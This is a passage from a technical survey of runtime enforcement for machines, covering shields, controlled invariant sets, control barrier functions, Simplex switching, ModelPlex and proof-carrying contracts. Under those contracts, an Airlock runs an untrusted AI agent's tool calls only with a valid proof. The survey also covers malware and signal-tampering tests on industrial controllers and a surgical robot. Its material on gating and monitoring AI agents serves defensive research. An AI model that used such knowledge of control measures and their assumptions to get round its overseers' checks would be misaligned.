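The original theory also assumes that an enforcer can both suppress and insert every event. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) separates the two abilities, so an enforcer may be able to suppress and insert an event, only suppress it, only insert it, or do neither. The paper calls an event "controllable" only in the first case, whereas the term usually covers any event that a checker can prevent.

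| | Enforcer can suppress it | Enforcer cannot suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer can insert it** | *controllable*: "close", if the enforcer has access to the valve | *insertable*: an emergency stop that a button can also trigger directly |
| **Enforcer cannot insert it** | *suppressible*: a command that needs the controller's secret key | *observable*: a clock tick |

Earlier theories are special cases. Ligatti and colleagues treat every event as controllable, Schneider treats every event as suppressible, and Basin and colleagues allow both suppressible and observable events.

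Khoury and Hallé adapt the definition of renewal accordingly, so that an enforcer can withhold events until the next acceptable prefix only if all of those events are controllable. For the valve, ticks and usually sensor readings occur between "open" and "close", and the enforcer can't control them. Withholding "open" is therefore no longer a legitimate way to enforce the rule, which is consistent with what happened to the tank.

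### One output in every cycle

Many controllers run in a fixed cycle. They read the sensors, compute, and send commands, often many times a second, and the machine needs an output every time. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2017), in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define enforcement for such systems. Each event is a pair (*x*, *y*) of readings *x* and commands *y*. Write *E*(*σ*) for the enforcer's output after the sequence *σ*, and φ for the property. They impose five conditions:

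- *Soundness*: some continuation of *E*(*σ*) satisfies φ.
- *Monotonicity*: later events only add to the output, so the enforcer can't take anything back.
- *Instantaneity*: *E*(*σ*) has as many events as *σ*, so the enforcer can't delay, drop or add a whole event.
- *Transparency*: if *E*(*σ*) followed by the new event could still be continued so as to satisfy φ, the event passes unchanged.
- *Causality*: the enforcer first edits the readings if necessary, then lets the controller compute its commands from the edited readings, and then edits the commands if necessary.

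Under these conditions, an enforcer can change the contents of an event, such as turning "keep open" into "close" within one cycle. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that an enforcer exists for a property exactly when every non-violating state of the property's automaton can reach an accepting state in one or more steps. A rule that permits any first event but no second one cannot be enforced, because the enforcer has to output something in the second cycle.

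The framework accepts every property that a finite automaton with counters for time can express, including non-safety properties, but its conditions enforce only the property's safety closure. Soundness requires only that the output could still be continued correctly. A correct continuation always exists for "every 'open' is followed by a 'close'", so the enforcer would never change anything. This kind of enforcer therefore needs a deadline too.

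Letting an enforcer edit sensor readings also needs care. Pinisetty and colleagues give the example of a car whose driver brakes while cruise control is on. The enforcer passes on the brake signal and switches off the cruise signal, which is sensible because both are requests. A sensor reading, however, is a measurement. If the rule for a tank were "the level is never high", the enforcer would replace each high reading with a permitted one. The edited trace would satisfy the rule, but the tank would still overflow.

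### A pacemaker

Pinisetty and colleagues tested their method on a pacemaker, a device that stimulates the heart when it beats too slowly. The pacemaker receives signals from the upper chambers of the heart (the atria) and the lower ones (the ventricles), and can send an electrical pulse to either. The enforcer sits between the pacemaker and the heart. It leaves most of the pacemaker's work alone and enforces only a few rules:

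1. The pacemaker never stimulates the atria and ventricles at the same moment.
2. After an atrial beat, a ventricular beat follows within a set time.
3. After a ventricular beat, an atrial beat follows within a set time.
4. After a ventricular beat, the next one comes only after a minimum interval.
5. After a ventricular beat, the next one comes within a maximum interval.

A beat may be natural or caused by a pulse. If the time in the second rule is about to run out without a ventricular beat, the enforcer meets the deadline by changing the pacemaker's output from "no pulse" to "pulse", which a gate could not do.

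In the experiments, a simple pacemaker program ran with two simulated hearts on an 800 MHz processor. Each run covered 100,000 cycles of 1 ms, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Enforced rules | Extra running time, complex heart model | Extra running time, simple heart model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at a time | 0.67–1.42% | 6.59–10.14% |
| Rules 2 and 3 together | 4.61% | 25.02% |

The percentages depend heavily on how much computation the heart simulation takes, which a real pacemaker doesn't have to do, so the absolute added time is more informative. The two rules together added about 2.4 microseconds to a 1,000-microsecond cycle, though an implanted device would have a slower processor. The longest cycle was 583 microseconds without an enforcer, and the enforcers changed this by less than about 0.5%. This maximum comes from repeated simulation, so it is not a proven upper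 limit.

Counting whole cycles makes each time limit inexact by less than 1 ms, within the 5 ms that the pacemaker's specification tolerates. The experiments measured running time but not how well the enforcer protects a patient from a faulty pacemaker.

The fourth rule shows the difficulty with edited readings again. Taken literally, it covers natural beats too, but the enforcer can't stop a heart from beating early. It can only remove the beat's signal, and the pacemaker would then time its next pulse from an earlier beat and might send it too soon.

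### Shields

Two rules can also conflict. Suppose the time limit in the second rule is 150 ms and the minimum interval in the fourth is 400 ms. If an atrial beat comes 100 ms after a ventricular one, the second rule requires another ventricular beat by 250 ms, but the fourth forbids it until 400 ms. Pinisetty and colleagues' enforcer could avoid the conflict by deleting the atrial signal, but an enforcer that doesn't change the readings has no output that satisfies both rules.

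*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) constructs enforcers of this second kind, called shields. A shield receives the readings and the controller's proposed commands, and may change only the commands. It must act without delay, so a permitted output must exist for any readings.

One can treat the construction as a game. In each step, the surroundings choose the readings, the controller proposes commands, and the shield chooses what the actuators receive. The shield loses if the property is ever violated. To find out whether it can always win, an algorithm works backwards through the property's automaton:

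1. Delete every state that represents a violation.
2. Delete every state in which some reading leaves the shield only outputs that lead to deleted states.
3. Repeat the second step until no more states disappear.

If the starting state survives, the shield can win by always choosing an output that leads to a surviving state.

Suppose a valve must receive "close" in the same step as any high reading. To protect the valve from wear, it must also not receive "close" in the two steps after an "open". If the reading right after an "open" is high, "close" breaks the second rule and any other output breaks the first. The algorithm therefore deletes the state that follows every "open", so the shield must never let an "open" through. If the first rule instead allows three steps for the "close", the rules no longer conflict, and the shield blocks "open" only while an earlier high reading has not yet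 been followed by a "close".

The engineer needs only the automaton for a few critical rules, not a model of the controller, so shields are practical for controllers that are too complex to verify in full. Unlike Ligatti and colleagues' conditions, the method also restricts what happens after a mistake. The shield should depart from the controller's commands as little as possible, and for at most *k* steps in a row, unless the controller makes another mistake in that time. As Pinisetty and colleagues note, the original shields did not handle properties with explicit time limits, though if the limit is small, the engineer can use the automaton's states to count steps.

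### Enforcers for industrial controllers

A hacked industrial controller may fail to send an important command. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu designed enforcers for this situation in *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* (2020). Each enforcer runs on the separate device described earlier and follows an automaton that defines the permitted events in every control cycle.

The enforcer suppresses any command that the automaton doesn't permit. If a required command is still missing when the controller sends the "end" signal at the end of its cycle, the enforcer issues permitted events itself until the cycle is complete, and only then starts the next one. This takes time, and an industrial controller stops with an error if a cycle lasts too long. Lanotte and colleagues therefore assume that the controller finishes in less than half the maximum cycle time.

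One rule for the water-treatment plant requires the valve to receive "close" within a set number of cycles after a request to open it, well before the tank would overflow. If malware drops the "close", the enforcer sends it by the last permitted cycle. Stephen McLaughlin's earlier device, C2, could suppress a bad command but couldn't supply a missing one. A second rule for the plant forbids requests to open and to close the valve within three cycles of each other, because rapid switching wears it out.

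Lanotte and colleagues prove that their enforcers are sound and transparent, and that an algorithm can build them in time proportional to the size of the rule multiplied by the number of different events. They also prove that:

- an enforced controller can always complete its cycle in a finite number of events;
- enforcer and controller never block each other, provided that the rule allows for the controller's waiting time at the start of each cycle;
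- an enforced controller keeps to its own rule when it runs in a network with other controllers, even if malware on several of them cooperates.

These proofs concern sequences of events, and the formal model does not include the physical state of the tank. The model lets the enforcer supply sensor signals when it completes a cycle. One rule allows a pump to start only after a high reading in the same cycle. If the controller skips the reading, the enforcer could satisfy this rule by issuing "high" and then "pump on", even if the tank is empty. A real device has to follow the branch that matches the actual reading.

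Enforcers can be tested without a physical plant. In *Formal Approaches to Control System Security*, Munteanu (2021) simulated the plant and implemented the enforcers in Verilog, a hardware description language. He then infected the controllers with malware designed to overflow a tank, damage the valve or damage a pump. For the valve and pump attacks, he compared runs with and without enforcement. For the overflow attack, he compared different sets of rules, because how well an enforcer protects the tank depends on its rules.

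### A deadline for the valve

Suppose now that a valve must receive "close" within 5 s of every "open", and that the clock ticks once a second. An enforcer that can insert "close" needs only a counter:

1. When "open" arrives, let it through and set the counter to zero.
2. At each tick, add one.
3. If "close" arrives, let it through and stop counting.
4. If the counter reaches five, send "close" and stop counting.

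With ticks every second, the fifth tick comes between 4 and 5 s after the "open". Waiting for a sixth could miss the deadline, so the enforcer sends "close" at the fifth. Counting the ticks takes only a few states, so a local checker can do it. The enforcer isn't perfectly transparent, since it may send "close" at 4.1 s when the controller would have sent it at 4.8 s. With ticks every 0.1 s, it can wait for the fiftieth tick and acts at most 0.1 s too early.

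The enforcer must also handle repeated "open" commands. If a second "open" resets the counter while the valve is still open, a faulty controller can keep the valve open forever by repeating the command every second. The counter should therefore start only at the first "open" after a "close". Even then, the controller can send "open" again right after the enforcer's "close". The valve would be shut for only a moment in every five seconds, and the tank could overflow even though every "close" arrived on time. Preventing this requires another rule, such as a minimum pause between openings.

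The enforcer can guarantee that the valve *receives* "close" within 5 s, as long as the clock, the enforcer and the connection work. It can't guarantee that the valve moves, because gravel may hold it open or its motor may have burnt out. Even a working valve takes time to shut. If it takes 2 s and the water must stop within 5 s, the enforcer has to send "close" at the third tick. Someone has to measure the closing time, which may increase as the valve ages.

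The deadline also does not ensure that the tank fills. If water flows at 2 litres a second and the tank needs 60 litres, one opening supplies at most 10 litres before the enforcer shuts the valve. A controller that sends one "open" command and then waits for a high reading will therefore wait forever. The enforcer could send more "open" commands until the tank is full, but it would then be doing the controller's job and would need the same protection against mistakes.

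### Waiting for later events

An enforcer that may delay its decisions can take later events into account, which is called *lookahead*. Computer scientists use *delay games* to study how much lookahead helps. One player produces an infinite sequence of inputs, one per step. The other produces a sequence of outputs, but may wait to see more inputs before choosing each output. The second player wins if the two sequences together satisfy a given property.

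For example, a milling machine must slow down two moves before every sharp corner. The inputs are the moves in the cutting program, and the outputs are the speeds. The correct speed for move 10 depends on whether move 12 is a corner, so a player can be sure of choosing it correctly only by first waiting for moves 11 and 12.

Three results establish how much waiting is useful when a finite automaton describes the property:

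- Hosch and Landweber (1972), in *Finite Delay Solutions for Sequential Conditions*, proved that an algorithm can determine whether some fixed delay is enough to win.
- Holtmann, Kaiser and Thomas (2010), in *Degrees of Lookahead in Regular Infinite Games*, proved that if any delay is enough, even one that keeps growing, then a fixed delay is enough too. Their bound on it is doubly exponential in the size of the automaton.
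- Klein and Zimmermann (2015), in *How Much Lookahead is Needed to Win Infinite Games?*, reduced the bound to a single exponential. They also showed that some properties really need an exponential delay, including some safety properties.

An exponential delay can be long for a machine. If the delay were 2 to the power of the number of states, ten states would mean 1,024 steps, or over 100 s if each step takes 0.1 s.

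A more basic problem is that a late output in the game counts as though it had been on time. The player may choose the speed for move 10 after seeing move 12, and it still counts as the speed for move 10. This works for the milling machine because the whole cutting program exists before the machine starts. The checker can read two moves ahead while the tool stands still, and the moves don't change in the meantime.

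An enforcer can't delay a carriage's commands like this. If it withholds the command for step 10 until it has seen the readings from steps 11 to 13, the command reaches the motor at least three steps late. At 3 m/s, the carriage has moved another 0.9 m by then. The readings also help little in judging the command, because the carriage hadn't received it when they were taken. For the valve, no delay is long enough, because the high reading that would trigger the "close" can only come after the "open" takes effect.

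A short delay can still be useful if the enforcer can calculate what will happen during it. The cruise-control enforcer by Sarwar and colleagues could do this because it had equations for the car's motion and treated the speed of the car in front as constant.

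## Limits on physical state: models of the machine and bounded prediction

A checker that cannot wait for later events may still be able to predict them if it has a *plant model*, a description of how the machine's physical state responds to commands. The carriage's most important requirement, that it never hits the wall, needs such a model. This requirement is a safety property of positions, because the first reading beyond 10 m completes a bad prefix. But the carriage has already hit the wall by then, so a gate has to refuse some earlier command, and it can identify that command only by calculating where the carriage would end up.

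No list of forbidden commands can replace this calculation. If a list permits any positive acceleration, however small, a controller that keeps repeating it from a standstill will eventually drive the carriage into the wall. To prevent this, the list must forbid every positive acceleration, and then the carriage can never approach the wall.

Even with the equations of motion, a checker can calculate position from the commands alone only for a short time, because small errors accumulate. If the machine accelerates by 0.01 m/s² more than commanded, the calculated position is wrong by 4.5 m after 30 s. In practice, the checker needs measurements of position and speed as well as the model.

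### States from which the carriage can still stop

A *controlled invariant set* is a set of physical states in which some available command can always keep the machine. Write *f*(*s*, *a*) for the state that follows *s* under the command *a*. A set *C* is controlled invariant if

for every *s* ∈ *C* there is a permitted command *a* such that *f*(*s*, *a*) ∈ *C*.

If *C* contains no collisions, the checker can prevent them by allowing a command only if the next state is in *C*. A machine that starts in *C* then never leaves it, and at least one command always passes the test, so the checker always has a fallback. If disturbances make several next states possible, all of them must be in *C*. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (de Niza, Andersson and Moreno) uses the same definition for drones and calls the members of such a set "enforceable states".

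The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, so there is always a largest one. A checker that uses the largest collision-free set refuses a command only if that command would make a collision unavoidable.

For the carriage, this set is easy to find. Braking at 2 m/s² from a speed *v* takes *v*²/4 metres. While the carriage moves towards the wall, it can still stop in time exactly when

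*x* + *v*²/4 ≤ 10.

If the carriage is standing still or moving away, *x* ≤ 10 is enough. Standing exactly at 10 m is allowed here. Each step of full braking leaves *x* + *v*²/4 unchanged, because the carriage moves forward by exactly as much as its stopping distance shrinks. Full braking therefore always keeps the carriage in the set.

Suppose that the carriage is at 8.9 m and moving at 2 m/s.

| Command | Next position | Next speed | Stopping distance | Sum |
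|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate at 2 m/s² | 9.11 m | 2.2 m/s | 1.21 m | 10.32 m |
| coast | 9.10 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 10.10 m |
| brake at 2 m/s² | 9.09 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.81 m | 9.90 m |

Of these three commands, only braking passes. Braking at 1 m/s² would also just pass. A test that checks only whether the carriage hits the wall in the next step accepts all three, since none takes the carriage beyond 9.11 m. If the controller then keeps coasting, that test accepts four more commands. At 9.9 m it rejects every command, but by then it is too late to keep the carriage from hitting the wall.

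Timing matters as much as the choice of command. If the carriage coasts for 0.1 s before braking, it would not stop until 10.10 m, so it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. A checker that takes 0.1 s to decide must therefore include this delay in its calculation.

The rule also tests only the state at the end of each step, so a slow carriage just short of the wall can run up to 0.9 mm past 10 m and roll back before the next tick. That overshoot is negligible on a railway but might matter in surgery. A stricter rule would check the positions within each step as well.

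### How far ahead to look

The checker can apply the rule without a formula for the set. It simulates the proposed command, followed by full braking until the carriage stops, and refuses the command if the carriage passes 10 m on the way. This is lookahead by prediction, and for the carriage a fixed horizon gives an exact answer about an unlimited future:

- A stopped carriage stays where it is for as long as its commands are zero.
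- Each braking step takes off 0.2 m/s, so at most 15 of them stop the carriage from its top speed of 3 m/s.
- No other commands would keep the carriage further from the wall than full braking does.

Predicting 15 braking steps after the proposed command is therefore enough. The check then accepts exactly the commands after which the carriage can still avoid the wall.

With a shorter horizon, the result depends on what the checker requires at the end of it. Suppose it predicts only five braking steps and requires no collision within them. It accepts a state in which the carriage is at 8.7 m and moving at 3 m/s, because five steps later the carriage has reached only 9.95 m, although it is still moving at 2 m/s. Also requiring the carriage to be standing still after five steps prevents this mistake, but limits its speed to 1 m/s.

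The same applies to a formal proof. A proof that nothing goes wrong within five steps does not cover the sixth step, unless it also shows that the machine ends up in a controlled invariant set.

For machines that cannot reach a safe resting state in bounded time, there may be no horizon that is long enough. A robot that balances on two wheels, for example, might fall over if it leans by more than 10°. In each step its lean doubles, and then the motors can correct it by up to 1°. At a lean of exactly 1°, the motors can just hold the robot where it is. From 1.001°, even full correction leaves the lean at 1.002° after one step and 1.004° after two, and the robot falls in the 14th step. From 1.000001°, it falls in the 24th. For any horizon an engineer chooses, there is a lean slightly above 1° from which the robot falls just after the horizon ends.

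The robot has a controlled invariant set, namely all leans of up to 1° to either side. A checker that uses this set needs to look only one step ahead. So a good description of the safe states, if someone can find one, can replace a long prediction.

### Finding the set

An engineer can look for the set by working backwards from the failures, as shield synthesis does with the states of an automaton, and repeatedly deleting states from which every command leads to a failure or a deleted state. For the carriage, the deletions end after 15 rounds. For the balancing robot they never end, because the largest remaining lean shrinks from 10° to 5.5°, 3.25°, 2.125° and so on towards 1° without reaching it. Every intermediate set is too large, so an engineer who stops early gets an unsafe rule.

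It may be easier to guess a smaller set and prove that it is controlled invariant. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that finding invariant sets generally takes a lot of computation, and that the approach mainly suits simple requirements, such as avoiding an obstacle.

*Reachability analysis* can also work forwards from the machine's present state. It calculates a set that contains every state the machine could enter under any disturbance within given limits. A set that is too large only makes the checker reject some safe commands, but one that is too small may let it accept a command that leads to a collision.

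A *control barrier function* describes the safe set with a single number *h*(*s*), which is non-negative inside the set and negative outside. For the approaching carriage, *h* can be the distance left over after braking:

*h* = 10 − *x* − *v*²/4.

At 8.9 m and 2 m/s, *h* is 0.1 m. The method also limits how quickly this margin may shrink. For a machine that moves in steps, the condition on the next state *s*′ is

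*h*(*s*′) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(*s*),

where γ is a number greater than 0 and at most 1. With γ = 1 this is the rule from before. With smaller values, the checker intervenes earlier and more gently. For example, at 8 m and 2 m/s the margin is 1 m, and with γ = 0.25 at least 0.75 m of it must remain after the next step. Coasting leaves 0.80 m and passes. Accelerating at 2 m/s² leaves 0.58 m and fails. An enforcer would typically replace that command with the nearest one that passes, which is an acceleration of about 0.47 m/s².

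Engineers must prove that every state with a non-negative *h* has a permitted command that meets the condition. Some functions that separate collisions from other states fail this requirement. For example, the distance to the wall, 10 − *x*, is positive when the carriage is at 9.9 m and moving at 3 m/s, but no command can keep it from becoming negative. Control engineers often state the condition for continuous time, using the rate at which *h* changes. A computer that sends commands only every 0.1 s then needs an extra margin for the time between commands.

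### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can also build the rule around a second controller. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the machine. A simple, trusted controller takes over before the machine reaches a state the simple one could not handle. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switch, so the complex one can be a neural network or a person.

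Abate, Feron and Coogan extend this idea so that the machine may leave the states the backup controller can handle, provided that it has a known way back. Their checker repeats four steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command and, on request, the commands it intends to send afterwards.
2. The checker predicts the result with a plant model, and runs a monitor for the requirement on the predicted trace.
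3. If the predicted trace returns to the backup controller's region within a fixed number of steps, without a violation, the checker applies the first command and stores the rest.
4. Otherwise, it sends the commands it stored last time, which lead back to that region, and then hands over to the backup controller.

If disturbances are possible, the checker predicts a set of states, and the whole set must end up in the region. Abate and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in the region then always meets its requirement. A bounded prediction is enough because it ends in a controlled invariant set. The state also includes the monitor's state, so the method can handle rules about both positions and the order of events.

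They tested it on a one-tenth-scale model car. The rule, taken from the film *Back to the Future*, required the car to be going faster than 2 m/s when it passed a clock tower 2.54 m from the start. The backup controller could only brake, so its region contained the states from which the car could still stop before the tower. The driver's commands reached the car 250 ms late, which gave the checker a short sequence of commands to examine.

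In one scenario reported by Abate and colleagues, the driver accelerated until the car had left the backup controller's region, and then sent commands that might have taken it past the tower too slowly. The checker switched to its stored commands, and the car passed the tower fast enough, whereas braking at that point would have been the wrong fallback.

Like the milling machine's rule, the formula ¬tower U (tower ∧ fast) is not a safety property, although the paper calls it one. It requires the car to pass the tower eventually, but the backup controller may stop the car for good before the tower. The theorem therefore needs the weak until, W, in place of U, while the monitor stays the same.

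### Checking the model itself

All these methods depend on the model of the machine. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, also checks during operation whether the machine still behaves as the model predicts. Engineers first prove that the model is safe, using a logic for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. ModelPlex then derives arithmetic conditions from the model and proves that they are correct. Some conditions apply to a controller's decision before it takes effect, and others to the change between two successive sensor readings.

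If the carriage brakes at 2 m/s² from a speed of 2 m/s, the next speed reading should be 1.8 m/s. If it is 1.9 m/s, the brakes are producing only half the deceleration the model assumes, so the condition fails and a fallback begins. The fallback uses the same brakes, so if the carriage started this step at 8.9 m, it now needs about 1.8 m to stop and has 0.9 m left. Checking the model catches a mismatch only after it has affected the carriage's motion, so the safe set needs enough margin for the fallback to work afterwards.

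| Method | What it provides | What engineers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | A set that contains every state the machine could enter | The plant model, the limits on disturbances, the program that calculates the set |
| Control barrier function | A safety margin and a limit on how fast it may shrink | The plant model, the proof that a suitable command always exists |
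| Simplex architecture | A timely switch to a simple controller | The simple controller, the switch, the model used to decide when to switch |
| ModelPlex | A proof that carries over from the model to the machine while the checks succeed | The readings, the proof tools, the fallback after a failed check |

All four also depend on readings of the machine's state, and errors in those readings call for assumptions of their own.

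### Proof-Carrying Contracts

In the methods described so far, the checker or its designers have to work out which commands are safe. Ciliberto and colleagues leave most of this work to the untrusted AI agent. Under a proof-carrying contract, the agent sends a machine-checkable proof with every tool request. A program called the Airlock runs the tool only if the proof is correct, and the agent has no other way to act on whatever the contract protects.

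The Airlock itself determines what the agent has to prove. It derives this statement, called the *obligation*, from three things:

- a constraint *C* on states, which the parties to the contract agree in advance;
- the *view*, meaning the part of the current state that the agent can see;
- a *transition model* of the tool, which lists the states *s*′ that may occur while the tool runs with a given input from a given state *s*.

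The model must include states that occur halfway through a call, and changes that other people or systems cause in the meantime. For a given input and view, the obligation is:

for every state *s* that fits the view and satisfies *C*, the model allows at least one state *s*′, and every *s*′ that it allows satisfies *C*.

The agent therefore has to consider every state it cannot rule out. The words "at least one" are needed because the model allows no states for a call outside its scope. Without them, "every state satisfies *C*" would automatically be true for such a call, and the agent could have it approved without knowing its effects.

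Finding a proof takes time, and the state may change before the agent is done. Ciliberto and colleagues handle this with *delayed obligations*. The agent names the view it started from and a number *n*. It must then prove that its call would be acceptable after any number of steps, up to *n*, of the Airlock's own control routine. If the proof arrives within *n* steps and no other call has run in between, the Airlock executes the call.

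This routine, the *control step*, manages the system while the agent is idle or still searching for a proof. In the suggested design, it reads the state and waits for a fixed period if waiting cannot break *C*. If waiting might break *C*, it repairs the state where it can, and otherwise ends the contract by an agreed procedure. The Airlock is therefore an enforcer as well as a gate, so it can meet some deadlines that a gate alone cannot, for example by starting a refund before the contract expires.

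The carriage illustrates how the parts fit together, although Ciliberto and colleagues do not discuss such a machine. Let *C* be the rule *x* + *v*²/4 ≤ 10, and let "waiting" mean coasting. At 2 m/s the control step can coast as long as the carriage is no further than 8.8 m, and beyond that it has to brake. Suppose the agent sees the carriage at 5 m and wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one step. While the agent works on its proof, the carriage coasts 0.2 m per step. Accelerating is acceptable at 8.4 m, which the carriage reaches after 17 steps, but not at 8.6 m. The agent therefore has at most 17 steps, or 1.7 s, to finish the proof. Once the carriage has stopped, the agent has no time limit.

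Ciliberto and colleagues prove that *C* holds at every moment from the start of a contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. Their theorem has four assumptions:

1. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. Each transition model covers every state that can actually occur while the tool runs. They call this *coverage*.
3. The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies *C*, and preserves *C* from every such state.
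4. The Airlock runs as specified.

None of these concerns the agent's intentions or abilities. To conclude that the world is safe, and not only the recorded state, they also assume that the record is accurate, that *C* is strong enough for the protection the parties want, and that the agent is isolated from everything except the Airlock. They checked their proofs with Lean.

Coverage is the hardest assumption to meet on a physical machine. On a wet rail, the carriage might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 2 m instead of 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the model does not allow for this, the carriage can still hit the wall even though the agent's proof is valid. The model can include more possibilities, but then the agent has more to prove and the Airlock accepts fewer commands.

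The third assumption also limits what the parties may choose as *C*. For moving machines, Ciliberto and colleagues overstate how much work their method saves the parties. They argue that a car crash is easy to describe, whereas it is much harder to identify every situation in which accelerating or braking could lead to one, so the parties state only what must hold and the agent supplies the reasoning for each action. But *C* has to be a controlled invariant set, and somebody still has to find one before the contract starts. If *C* is only the condition *x* ≤ 10, no control step can always preserve it, for the same reason that the distance to the wall fails as a barrier function. The parties may describe the set indirectly, for instance as "all states from which full braking avoids the wall", but they must also prove that the control step keeps the carriage in it.

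All the worked examples are software tool calls. In the main one, a travel agency's AI agent books hotels within a budget of €2,000 and may send the client's passport only to the consulate. Others concern payments and a trading account. The paper contains no performance measurements. Ciliberto and colleagues say an evaluation should check whether contracts express what the parties want, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether they complete useful work at a reasonable cost. They add that it should also count rejected calls, since a system that rejects everything would otherwise look perfect.

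*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on finding proofs. Its benchmark includes 24 tasks in which an AI agent has to satisfy one of three established verification tools, including Lean. Over three runs, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved an average of 16 tasks, and one using GPT-5.6 Terra solved about 12. In another part of the benchmark, where the agent exchanges several messages with a verifier, Sol's successful attempts took 269 s on average.

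That is far longer than the 1.7 s available on the carriage, but Shu and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that all the weaker models could solve. The carriage's proof obligation takes only a little arithmetic, which ordinary proof automation should manage. The delay would matter more for a robot arm moving among obstacles, where each movement might need a new geometrical argument.

### A drone and its deadline

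de Niza and colleagues tested an enforcer on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A person steered it with a game controller, as a stand-in for a machine-learning system whose commands nobody can predict. Six cameras in the laboratory tracked its position.

The enforcer kept a margin along each side of the fence, equal to the furthest the drone could travel in one control period plus the distance it could still drift after the enforcer ordered it back. Inside this margin, the enforcer replaced the commanded direction with one that led away from the fence. Hovering serves the same purpose for the drone as standing still does for the carriage, at least until the battery runs low.

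The main difficulty was the enforcer's speed. It checked each command with Z3, a general-purpose program for solving logical formulas, and de Niza and colleagues could not guarantee how long Z3 would take. Storing earlier results made the checks faster but did not set an upper limit on how long they could take.

A *temporal enforcer* handles late commands. The operating system gives each task a time budget and keeps a small part of it in reserve. If the task has not produced a command when the rest of the budget runs out, a short piece of verified code uses the reserve to send a hover command. When Z3 took too long during the experiments, this code kept the drone inside the fence. The delayed command may still arrive afterwards, and because it was calculated from old readings, engineers need another rule for whether to use it.

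de Niza and colleagues do not report how many flights they made, how often the hover command was needed or how close the drone came to the fence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a checker needs a deadline of its own, and weak evidence about how reliably this one works.

### A surgical robot

RAVEN II is a surgical robot built for research. Every millisecond, its control software compares a new command with fixed thresholds, then sends it to the motors. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports tests on the robot that compared these thresholds with a check that predicts how the arm will move.

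The check is meant to prevent the instrument's tip from jumping more than 1 mm within 1 to 2 ms, a limit based on surgeons' advice. Predicting one step ahead is enough for this, because such a jump happens within a step or two. But the check does not establish that the instrument stays clear of an artery, which would require a map of the patient and a longer prediction.

The model contains equations for the motors and for three of the seven joints, which mainly determine the position of the tip. One prediction took 0.011 ms on average, about 1% of the control cycle. When Alemzadeh and colleagues ran the model alongside the real robot, its estimate for the joint that slides the instrument in and out was wrong by 1.3 mm on average, which is more than the jump the check has to detect. The check can tolerate this error because it uses the predicted change over one step, which is little affected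 by an error that builds up slowly.

The alarm limits were set from 600 simulated runs without faults. To reduce false alarms, the check raised an alarm only when the motor's acceleration, the motor's speed and the joint's speed were all abnormal. In later simulated runs, software altered either the operator's inputs or the commands to the motors.

| Altered signal | Simulated runs | Check | Unsafe jumps detected | False alarms in harmless cases |
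|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's inputs | 1,925 | Prediction with the model | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Operator's inputs | 1,925 | Fixed thresholds | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Motor commands | 1,361 | Prediction with the model | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Motor commands | 1,361 | Fixed thresholds | 81.0% | 4.6% |

The predictions detected many more of the unsafe jumps than the fixed thresholds did, and could do so before the arm moved, while the thresholds often reacted only after the jump. But the predictions also caused more false alarms, which the paper's headline figure of 90% average accuracy does not show. An alarm either holds the arm in its last safe position or triggers an emergency stop, and both can cause harm during an operation. Since these runs contained deliberately altered signals, the results do not show how often the check would raise false alarms in ordinary surgery.

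Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) examined false alarms on the same type of robot more closely in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*. They altered recordings from a physical robot and measured how small a deviation their detector could find. The detector analyses movements that have already happened, so it is a monitor and could not replace a gate.

They first used a measure that needs no alarm threshold. A deviation counted as detectable if the detector scored an altered stretch of recording higher than an unaltered one in at least 90% of pairs. By this measure, the detector found a sudden shift of 0.14 mm in the reported tip position, well below the 1 mm they treat as acceptable. A shift that built up gradually over a fifth of a second had to reach 1.30 mm to be detectable.

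In an operating theatre, however, the detector needs a threshold. It makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so one false alarm per thousand decisions would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. Zhang and colleagues found no workable threshold for any of their changes to the reported position, at any false-alarm rate they could estimate from their data.

They also tested a simpler check that compared the position the controller requested with the position the robot reported. It detected altered motor commands once the tip had moved 0.53 mm. It detected an altered target position only at 2.85 mm, because the arm follows a wrong target as accurately as a correct one, so the difference between the two positions soon disappears.

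During six hours of normal movement with a 500 g load and no tampering, the reported angle of one of the robot's joints drifted by 0.8° from the angle that an external sensor measured. The detector missed this drift because the change within each fifth of a second was far smaller than the ordinary noise.

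## Assumptions about the surroundings and the sensors

The checker for the carriage could treat the wall as fixed. If a person stands on the rail, the safe distance also depends on where the person moves while the carriage brakes. From 2 m/s, the carriage needs 1 s and 1 m to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace, covers 1.6 m in that second, so the gap must be at least 2.6 m when braking starts. If the brakes respond 0.1 s late, the two come another 0.36 m closer, and the gap must be at least 2.96 m.

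A carriage at speed *v* stops after *v*/2 seconds. If the person approaches at no more than *w* and the brakes respond at once, the gap must therefore be at least

*v*²/4 + *wv*/2.

Full braking preserves this condition at every step, whatever the person does within the limit, so the checker can use the condition the same way it used the rule for the wall. The required gap depends heavily on *w*.

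| Fastest approach by the person | Gap needed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s (standing still) | 1.0 m |
| 1.6 m/s (walking) | 2.6 m |
| 5 m/s (running) | 6.0 m |
| no limit | no gap is enough |

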